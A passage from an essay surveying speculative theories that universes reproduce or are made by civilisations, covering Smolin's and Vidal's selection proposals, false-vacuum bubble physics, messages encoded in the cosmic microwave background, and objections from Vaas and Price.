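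A change that ruins a universe may be small compared with the constant itself, but Smolin can suppose that his changes are small compared with the range that permits life. If each birth moves a constant up or down by a thousandth of the width of that range, and the parents are spread evenly across it, only about one daughter in a thousand falls outside. If 30 constants vary independently, about three in a hundred daughters do, so a universe with billions of daughters would still have billions within the range. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows how large the changes would be, so they show only that Vidal's objection isn't decisive. Smaller steps also make the search slower, and Smolin acknowledges that a line of universes starting from random constants would need a long chain of descendants to reach a peak.

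In the same paper, Vidal reports a result that weakens his premise. Victor Stenger generated 100 imaginary universes by randomly varying the strengths of two forces and the masses of the electron and proton over ten orders of magnitude. Most had stars that lived long enough to make heavy elements. Vidal notes that we can't tell from this whether planets or life would follow. By 2013 he considered it an open question whether Smolin's universes could reproduce fast enough to make up for the failures.

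Vidal's own proposal, cosmological artificial selection, is for intelligent beings to do the trial and error in simulation. In *The Future of Scientific Simulations* (2008), he extrapolates from the growth of computing to a simulation of an entire universe, including its biological and cultural evolution. A civilisation could run many such simulations with different constants and pick the set with the best results. It would then make a real universe with those constants, possibly through a black hole. If all went well, intelligent life in the new universe would eventually do the same.

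Vidal expects this to be much faster than waiting for real universes to vary at random. He compares it with breeding, which he cites as taking 5,000 generations to get from a wolf to a chihuahua, while natural selection took 200,000 to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*.

### Reproduction as an answer to heat death

Vidal thinks civilisations will make new universes because of heat death. The stars will burn out, and even very massive black holes will evaporate in about $10^{98}$ years. Darwin called it "an intolerable thought" that all sentient beings were doomed to annihilation after such long, slow progress, and Vidal agrees. Reproduction lets life continue even though individual organisms age, and he suggests that universes could continue in the same way.

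He considers other ways a civilisation might survive forever. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that it could live on a finite store of energy by hibernating for longer and longer periods, but this fails if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Another idea is to use computers that never erase information, since in principle they need not use up energy. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, answer that a finite supply of information allows only a finite number of distinct computations, so a mind running on such a computer would eventually run out of new thoughts.

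Making a universe would not save the makers, though. Vidal doubts that they could even send information into it, because the parent and daughter universes would have no causal connection after the daughter formed. He also has to assume that the daughter starts with a fresh supply of usable energy, and he calls the question of where an endless cycle would get its energy "exquisitely difficult". Even if that works, only life in general escapes heat death, so a civilisation has a reason to make a universe if it wants life to continue somewhere, but not if it only wants to save itself.

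### Philosophy, by Vidal's own account

Vidal says that his own theory, cosmological artificial selection, is philosophy, not science. He calls a speculation scientific if there are strong reasons to think that future observations will support or refute it, and he puts Smolin's theory in this class. He defines a philosophical speculation as one that extrapolates from science to answer a philosophical question.

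Vidal still thinks one can judge such theories. In 2010 he gave three criteria. Other things being equal, a philosophical system is better if it fits the natural sciences better, resolves a broader range of philosophical questions and is more coherent. In *The Beginning and the End* he compares eleven positions on the universe's origin, its future, the meaning of life and the underlying metaphysics. Only three address all four: belief in God, his own theory, and the physicist Frank Tipler's Omega Point theory, in which a collapsing universe provides unlimited computation. He sets God aside as supernatural. He regards Tipler's theory as largely theological, and the universe's accelerating expansion contradicts the collapse it requires.

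Vidal's comparison depends mostly on the criterion of breadth, which is the weakest of the three. A theory that answers more questions also makes more claims, any of which may be false. Vidal admits that Smolin's theory is "much better" if the only question is why the laws and constants are as they are. His own theory ranks higher because he includes questions that Smolin never set out to answer.

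Vidal's papers of 2008 and 2010 describe universe-making as a future event. One could accept that and still believe that our own universe came from God or from chance. The theory explains our universe's physical constants only in a stronger version, in which an earlier civilisation made our universe too.

### Six levels of universe-making

Vidal distinguishes six levels of control that makers of universes might have, extending a list of three by the science writer John Gribbin. The last column of this table is not part of Vidal's scheme.

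| Level | What the makers do | What would explain life-friendly constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Blind | There are no makers, as in Smolin's theory | Selection |
| 2. Accidental | They make black holes for other reasons, as in Crane's | Selection |
| 3. Artificial black hole production | They make universes on purpose but don't influence them | Selection |
| 4. Cosmic breeder | They nudge the constants in a chosen direction | Selection and design together |
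| 5. Cosmic engineer | They set the constants precisely | Design |
| 6. God player | They can make any possible universe | Design |

At the first three levels, nobody chooses the constants. If most universes suit life, it is because such universes left more descendants, which requires a large population and many generations. A cosmic engineer could make a life-friendly universe at the first attempt, and it would suit life because the engineer wanted it to. The breeder is in between, since a daughter universe still inherits most of its features from its parent, but its makers choose the direction of change.

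"Artificial selection" suggests a breeder, and Vidal considers this level the most faithful to the metaphor, but simulation brings his theory closer to engineering. A dog breeder chooses among real dogs, which then pass on the trait, whereas simulated universes have no descendants. The makers use them to find out which constants to choose, and must then build a universe with those constants, as an architect tries out models before building a house. This is design, even if it proceeds by trial and error. Vidal says that his theory does not need a real multiverse, because a virtual one is enough for selection.

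He is wary of the word "design" because people associate it with the supernatural, and the makers he proposes are natural beings. The distinction is fair, but his proposal still explains the constants by the makers' knowledge and aims.

### How much could anyone simulate?

Vidal expects computing power to keep growing until it meets the limits of physics. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman calculate one such limit, the most information a civilisation could process in the entire future of an accelerating universe.

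Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilisation that sends machines outwards at nearly the speed of light to convert matter into radiation and beam it home. An accelerating universe has a horizon beyond which everything recedes faster than light and can never be reached. Radiation can get back only from machines that have gone less than halfway to the horizon, which limits collection to an eighth of the volume. The expansion of space also weakens the radiation on its way home, on average to an eighth of its energy. They estimate that the civilisation can therefore collect at most about $3.5 \times 10^{67}$ joules, or about one sixty-fourth of the energy within the horizon. Correcting for the matter in today's universe would roughly double this, but they use the smaller figure to calculate their limit on computing.

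The next step is the cost of computing. An accelerating universe has a minimum temperature, $T = \hbar H / 2\pi k$, where $H$ is the expansion rate, $\hbar$ the reduced Planck constant and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. A computer can stay colder than this only by constantly spending energy. Processing one bit at temperature $T$ costs at least $kT \ln 2$, so with total energy $E$ the number of bits is limited to

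$$N \le \frac{E}{kT \ln 2} \approx 1.35 \times 10^{120}$$

Spreading the work among distant computers yields only about a sixth as much. Krauss and Starkman conclude that computing power cannot keep doubling at its usual rate for more than about 600 years. They assume that the acceleration stays constant, and the limit would be much stricter if it increased.

*The problem of what exists* reports Lloyd's estimate that all the matter in the observable universe has processed at most about $10^{120}$ bits since the big bang. A civilisation could therefore simulate our universe's history in full detail about once. It would then have nothing left for trying other constants or making the universe it had chosen.

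Vaas asked how anything could simulate something of comparable complexity. Vidal agreed that this was highly problematic, but replied that a simplified simulation would be enough, just as breeders can produce the traits they want without understanding all the biology.

Some rough arithmetic, which is not Vidal's, partly supports him. The solar system contains about one part in $10^{23}$ of the ordinary matter in the observable universe. If the computation needed for a simulation rises in proportion to the matter in it, a civilisation could simulate a single planetary system in full detail for an enormous number of different sets of constants. So the limit does not rule out his proposal. But the makers want to know whether a universe will produce intelligent life that makes universes in turn, and this may depend on rare events that a small sample would miss. They would therefore have to make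 a universe they had only partly tested.

### What the makers would want

All four authors rely on minds or civilisations far more powerful than ours, but they differ on how much intelligence their proposals require and what they expect these minds or civilisations to want.

Crane's proposal requires building on a large scale more than it requires superior intelligence. He thinks robotic factories make his star-powered machine plausible. He assumes that its builders want knowledge and energy, and he argues for both aims. Neither aim requires them to care about other universes or to be wiser than we are.

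Harrison's makers are superior beings, though in Chown's account we can understand them. Harrison wrote that the goal in the evolution of intelligence might be "the creation of universes that foster intelligence". He presented this as "not inconceivably" true, which falls short of an argument. The motives he lists are also only possibilities. Vidal finds the wish to test a theory largely insufficient as a motive for making universes. He adds that if makers want universes more hospitable than their own, this pushes the fine-tuning question back to earlier universes.

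Gardner's copier is a biosphere at first, but in *The Intelligent Universe* (2007) he gives artificial intelligence a central part in the cosmic future. According to Vidal, Gardner argued in *Biocosm* that a high intelligence would make a new universe out of altruism. This is a much stronger assumption than Crane's, and without it Gardner's copier has no reason to make a universe. An intelligence could know how to make one without wishing to benefit whoever will live there, and the aims of an artificial mind would depend on how it came to exist.

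Vidal makes the most sustained case for why civilisations would want to make universes. Following the evolutionary theorist John Stewart, he holds that advanced civilisations come to value life and seek meaning. He adds that they would also want immortality and grow more aware that the universe is doomed. He thinks a mature civilisation would identify with the cosmos as a whole and go beyond the choice between selfishness and altruism.

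This is an appeal as well as a prediction, since Vidal hopes his thesis will help to awaken such an awareness. He concedes that one could see his theory as a self-fulfilling prophecy. *Clément Vidal*, a profile by his Brussels research centre, CLEA, still lists artificial cosmogenesis (his term for simulating and making universes) among his interests. But his current research aims are to study and encourage a "Global Brain" that connects people, software and machines, and to look for advanced extraterrestrial life in binary stars.

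Vidal compares heat death with global warming, which few people worried about until better information made them aware of the planet as a whole. But global warming affects people now alive and their children, while heat death threatens nobody for an almost unimaginably long time. Information alone has had little effect so far. Hermann von Helmholtz described heat death in 1854, yet Vidal remarks that there is surprisingly little interest in it.

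## Whether universes can be made, and whether makers would explain ours

Crane's method of making a universe works only if black holes open into new universes, which nobody has shown to happen. Harrison relied on a scheme that has been worked out in more detail. It starts from a tiny region of what physicists call false vacuum.

### How a bubble could become a universe

Many theories of particle physics allow a false vacuum, a state of space that holds a great deal of energy and can lose it only slowly. (The true vacuum is the state of lowest energy.) Guth, in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling*, explains how a false vacuum behaves by imagining a cylinder filled with it and closed by a piston. If the piston is pulled out, the false vacuum keeps the same mass density $\rho$, whereas a gas would thin out, so the energy in the cylinder increases. That energy must come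 from the work of pulling. The false vacuum therefore pulls inward on the piston, which means its pressure $p$ is negative. Setting the work equal to the energy gained gives $p = -\rho c^2$, where $c$ is the speed of light.

In general relativity, both mass density $\rho$ and pressure $p$ contribute to gravity. The rate at which gravity slows an expanding region is proportional to $\rho + 3p/c^2$, which equals $-2\rho$ for false vacuum. This is negative, so gravity speeds up the expansion, and a large enough region of false vacuum grows exponentially. Cosmologists think something like this drove inflation in our early universe.

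Guth uses an energy scale of $10^{14}$ GeV, about seven billion times the energy of a collision at the Large Hadron Collider. At that scale the region need only be about $10^{-24}$ centimetres across and have a mass of about 10 kilograms. Linde, in *Hard Art of the Universe Creation*, gives about a hundred kilograms for theories of this kind and adds that the mass falls as the energy density rises. Near the Planck scale, where quantum gravity dominates, a few hundred-thousandths of a gram would be enough. All these figures are rough.

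The makers would need a mass of only ten kilograms, but they would have to compress it to about $10^{74}$ grams per cubic centimetre. Guth "whimsically" assumes that some civilisation in the distant future can do this.

The new universe would eventually contain vastly more than ten kilograms of matter. This doesn't violate conservation of energy, because gravitational energy is negative and can cancel the growing energy of the false vacuum. When the false vacuum decays, its energy turns into a hot gas of particles, and the universe then evolves as in the ordinary big bang.

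The bubble would not swallow its makers, though the reason is less obvious. An observer outside sees a region with lower pressure than the empty space around it and expects it to shrink, while an observer inside expects it to inflate. Guth says both can be right because the bubble distorts space so badly. He pictures space as a flat sheet with a small blister on it. The blister swells by producing new space of its own, the sheet around it stays where it is, and the neck between them soon pinches off.

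The makers are left with only a black hole. *How to create a universe* quotes Farhi and Guth as inferring that anyone who makes a universe this way must also make a black hole. If Hawking is right about black holes, a ten-kilogram one would evaporate in less than a trillionth of a second and release about as much energy as 200 megatons of TNT.

### Getting round the singularity

A bubble lighter than a critical mass (ten kilograms in Guth's example) can start small and grow for a while, but then it collapses. A heavier bubble can grow forever, but the solution that describes it begins with a singularity, like the one that may have started the big bang. Guth remarks that no such singularities seem to exist today.

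Farhi and Guth showed in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* (1987) that a spherical bubble that grows into a universe must begin in a singularity, however its early stages are arranged. They used a theorem by Roger Penrose, which says that matter collapsing fast enough must end in a singularity. Applied backwards in time, the theorem implies that a region expanding fast enough must have begun in one. It assumes that no light ray ever meets negative energy, which holds in almost every theory of matter that leaves out quantum effects. They could not settle the question for non-spherical bubbles, but they thought the obstacle looked insurmountable.

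Farhi, Guth and Guven considered a quantum way round this problem in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory* (1990), and Harrison relied on their scheme. The makers produce a bubble below the critical mass, which needs no singularity. Left alone, the bubble would grow, stop and collapse. But quantum systems sometimes cross a barrier that they lack the energy to climb, which is called tunnelling. The small bubble might tunnel into a larger one of the same mass, which would then inflate.

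Farhi, Guth and Guven had to conjecture how to calculate the probability, because the path they found from the small bubble to the large one was not a proper spacetime. A second group got the same answer using another method. The probability is roughly $e^{-B}$, where $B$ rises with the fourth power of the ratio of the Planck energy to the energy scale of the false vacuum. So a scale ten times higher makes $B$ ten thousand times smaller. At $10^{14}$ GeV, $B$ is so large that Guth calls the probability "outrageously small" and says it is effectively zero for a laboratory, but the probability might not be negligible near the Planck scale.

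Linde doubts the calculation because it treats the bubble's wall as very thin, and he knows of no standard version of the newer inflation theories in which that would be accurate. He also doubts that anyone could make the small bubble. The only known way is to heat a patch of space until it changes state, and in realistic models this leaves the patch full of hot particles with far more energy than the false vacuum. Such a bubble would behave quite differently from the empty one in the calculation.

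Another problem is that a small bubble starts to collapse as soon as it stops growing, which leaves almost no time for tunnelling. Sakai, Nakao and colleagues (2006) avoid this in *The universe out of a monopole in the laboratory?* by starting with a magnetic monopole, a particle with a single magnetic pole. In their model a monopole has false vacuum at its centre and can be stable, so it wouldn't collapse before the makers could act. In one of their examples, adding about ten percent more mass turns a stable monopole into an inflating one. The makers might do this by letting a shell of field energy collapse onto the monopole. The inflating monopole still has a singularity in its past, but that singularity lies in the makers' future, so they don't have to find an existing one.

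Sakai and colleagues also find that a monopole could tunnel into the inflating state, and that this is likely if its energy scale is close to the Planck scale. But nobody has detected a monopole of any kind. It is also unclear whether the collision solution would survive small disturbances, which may create a new singularity inside the black hole.

Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman (2018), in *From Black Holes to Baby Universes*, add that planned accelerators might reach the necessary energies only if gravity is much stronger at tiny distances than it seems, as some versions of string theory allow. Even then, the experimenters might be unable to tell a new universe from an ordinary microscopic black hole. (One proposal is that the two would radiate at different rates.)

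So known physics doesn't forbid making a universe, but nobody has a method that works. Even a working method might do little to support selection by intelligence, because Guth expects inflation to produce child universes by itself, presumably in infinite numbers. If it does, the universes made by intelligent life would be a vanishing share of the total, which is a worse version of the problem that natural black holes would cause for Harrison.

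### What makers could pass on

Selection also requires daughter universes to resemble their parents. In the simplest bubble model, the false vacuum inside the bubble decays to the same true vacuum that exists outside, so the new universe should have its parent's constants. But then every universe in the family has the same constants, which leaves no variation for selection to act on.

String theory seems to allow an enormous number of different vacuums, each with its own constants. A bubble might settle into any of them, so heredity could be lost altogether. Vaas points out that if inflation never ends in the universe the makers start, anything physically possible might eventually appear there. Selection needs daughter universes that differ from their parents, but only slightly. Makers who could choose the vacuum could arrange that, and they would be at the fourth or fifth of Vidal's six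 levels. But none of the schemes above includes a way to choose, so makers who relied on them would be at the third level, making universes on purpose without influencing them.

Linde nevertheless suggested that makers might use the constants to send a message. The constants are attractive for this because inflation would stretch a message written in most other places so much that, as Vaas puts it, anyone in the new universe would live in a tiny corner of a single letter. Merali (2017), in *The idea of creating a new universe in the lab*, recounts that when Linde submitted a paper in 1991 remarking that a "physicist hacker" might have put our universe together, the referees objected to the remark as a dirty joke.

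Hsu and Zee, in *Message in the Sky*, propose the cosmic microwave background instead, the faint radiation left over from the big bang. Its temperature varies slightly across the sky, and astronomers can measure the strength of the variations at each angular size. The pattern of hot and cold spots depends on where the observer is, but the underlying strengths are the same for everyone. Makers could adjust the field that drives inflation so that the variations at a given size are above average, below average or exactly average, giving an alphabet of three symbols. Hsu and Zee suggest using it to announce the mathematical structure of the forces of nature.

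Each observer sees only one sky, which provides a limited number of samples at each angular size and so leaves room for at most about 100,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes. In *The Real Message in the Sky*, Scott and Zibin replied that a long message would be at least as specific to one observer as a message in tea leaves. They estimated that a message everyone could read would hold about 300 bits. Hsu and Zee think the assumptions behind the lower figure are arbitrary, but that 300 bits would be enough for their proposed announcement anyway. *Searching for a message in the angular power spectrum* (2020) calls Hsu and Zee's proposal earnest, unlike some other hunts for oddities in the microwave sky. No such message is known.

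All this assumes that the makers can already adjust the laws of the new universe in fine detail. If so, they can give it suitable constants directly, and the message isn't needed for selection. A message would be more useful for passing on the wish to make universes, or the instructions for making them, though 12 kilobytes is not much space for instructions that our physicists haven't found.

Moving into a new universe looks even harder than making one. The neck connecting it to ours pinches off, and keeping one open wide enough to travel through would take matter with negative energy. Quantum theory allows small amounts, but Vaas notes that it also seems to limit how much, and that nobody is sure how far those limits apply. This difficulty weakens the best motive for copying the constants faithfully, which was that the makers would have to live with them.

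### Who made the makers?

Even if makers can do all of this, they must have lived in a universe that permitted intelligent life. If earlier makers produced that universe too, the same question arises about the universe they lived in. Vaas considers this a major objection.

Michael Price, an evolution researcher at Brunel University London, accepts that the chain probably had a start. In a passage that Vaas quotes, he writes that unless life-friendly universes go back forever, a process without intelligence must have produced one at some point. Makers could then have multiplied it. Vaas gives a reason to think ours is one of the copies. If the chain is long, it would be a strange coincidence for us to live in the first universe.

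The reply works as a claim about numbers, provided that makers produce more life-friendly universes than blind processes do. It does less to explain fine-tuning. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one random universe in a million permits intelligent life. A blind process would need roughly a million attempts to produce the first makers. Those attempts would already form a multiverse, and the weak anthropic principle explains why its only observers live in a universe that suits them. Makers can explain why such universes later became common, but they are not needed to explain why observers find themselves in one.

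A better version of the reply is that the first universe may have been barely good enough, with perhaps one successful civilisation in all of it, and its descendants may have improved through selection or design. Vaas allows that the makers' universe could have been simpler than ours, though not too simple. Unlike the anthropic principle, makers would then explain any way in which our universe suits civilisations better than it had to.

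In *The Beginning and the End*, Vidal objects to the word "create" because it suggests an origin out of nothing, whereas his makers work with something that already exists. That describes his theory fairly, but it leaves the origin of what they work with unexplained. He also considers an endless cycle, which would have no first makers to explain. Every universe in the cycle would have a cause, but this leaves open why the cycle contains inhabited universes rather than empty ones.

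Vaas connects a further objection with John Byl's 1996 reply to Harrison. An explanation should normally be simpler than what it explains, and beings who can engineer a universe seem more complex than the universe whose features they are supposed to explain. Simplicity is too strong a requirement as a general rule, since archaeologists explain a flint axe by saying that a human being made it, and human beings are far more complex than axes. But we have other evidence that human beings existed, and we have no other evidence that makers of universes do.

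A defender can also say that the makers evolved from simple beginnings, so their complexity is not an extra assumption. I think this answer works only if the defender can explain why the makers' own universe was suited to life, which leads back to the regress.

Vaas's oddest objection, which may be one of his best, is that intelligent beings can destroy as well as make. They might set off a change in the vacuum that wipes out all complex structure, perhaps because they don't want to share. In the terms used for Crane, $e$ would then be negative, and selection would work against universes containing intelligence. Vaas also suggests that our universe could be the unintended result of a particle experiment, in which case nobody chose its constants.

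### What makers add to a multiverse

Vaas (2009), in *Cosmological Artificial Selection*, calls a multiverse the most promising explanation of fine-tuning. Combined with the weak anthropic principle, it requires no makers, motives or technology. Selection by intelligence requires makers in addition to most of what the multiverse explanation requires, since an unguided process had to produce the first makers.

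The maker hypothesis could justify its extra assumptions by making an extra prediction. Gardner's test, that intelligence should arise robustly, can be made more exact. If universes reproduce through civilisations, ours should be good at producing civilisations that reach the technology needed to make universes. If every civilisation makes the same number of daughter universes, a line of universes with a thousand such civilisations in each outgrows a line with one in each by a factor of a thousand every generation. Most universes should then end up near a peak in the number of makers, as universes in Smolin's proposal end up near a peak in the number of black holes.

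The contrast is less sharp if we are typical observers, as many users of the anthropic principle assume. Most observers live in universes with many observers, so a crowded universe would then be unsurprising even without makers. Distinguishing the two explanations would require constants that make advanced technology easier without making observers more common, and nobody has identified any.

A universe empty of other life would be more informative. Vaas noted in 2019 that we know of no life beyond Earth, let alone intelligent life. This counts somewhat against selection by intelligence, but astronomers have searched only a small part of our galaxy, and civilisations might be hard to see. Perhaps, too, no small change in the constants would produce more civilisations. As with Harrison's makers, a line of universes can survive with very few successes.

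Intelligent life on Earth is little direct evidence of how common it is elsewhere, since we would find ourselves on a planet with intelligent life however rare such planets were. The time it took to appear may be better evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this time was suspiciously long, about four and a half billion years, when the brightening sun may leave Earth habitable for only another billion or so. There is no obvious reason why intelligence should usually take about as long to evolve as its planet stays habitable. But if it usually takes far longer, it will tend to appear late on the few planets where it appears at all. Carter concluded that the path to intelligence included at least one step, but probably no more than two, that was very unlikely to happen in the time available. Later writers call these "hard steps" and have allowed for more of them.

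Critics answer that some of these steps may have been impossible until the planet changed, for instance until there was enough oxygen in the air for large animals. Intelligence might then be common on planets that change as Earth did. If Carter is right, civilisations are surprisingly rare for a universe shaped by selection for them. The critics' answer would remove that difficulty without weakening the anthropic explanation.

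### Life as the universe's adaptation

In Brunel University London's *Is life more likely than black holes to be an adaptation*, Price gives a more direct argument that life plays a part in the reproduction of universes. Biologists recognise an adaptation by its improbable complexity. They infer that natural selection produced the eye, for example, because it is too intricate to be an accident. If selection also acts on universes, as Smolin proposes, we should look for the universe's adaptation among the most improbably complex things in it. Living organisms are more complex than anything else we know, so life is more likely than black holes to be the adaptation. Price speculates that the function of intelligence is to make new universes.

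He describes organisms as the least entropic things known, which isn't quite right, because a crystal cooled almost to absolute zero has less entropy than a mouse of the same mass. His argument requires the kind of complexity that selection produces, and a mouse has more of that than a crystal does.

Improbable complexity is evidence of selection because little else could explain it, but selection among organisms already explains the mouse's complexity without any selection among universes. A tapeworm living in a dog is also very complex, but it is an organism with its own history of adaptation, not one of the dog's adaptations. The dog only provides the conditions for it. Life could be related to the universe in the same way.

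Selection among universes might still explain the constants that let biology get started. But we can't tell from the complexity of organisms whether that selection favoured life or something else that needs similar conditions, such as black holes from massive stars. Price would have to show that universes with life produce more daughter universes. Vaas asks why they should, and observes that the evidence for numerous black holes is overwhelming, while Earth is still the only place where we know of life.
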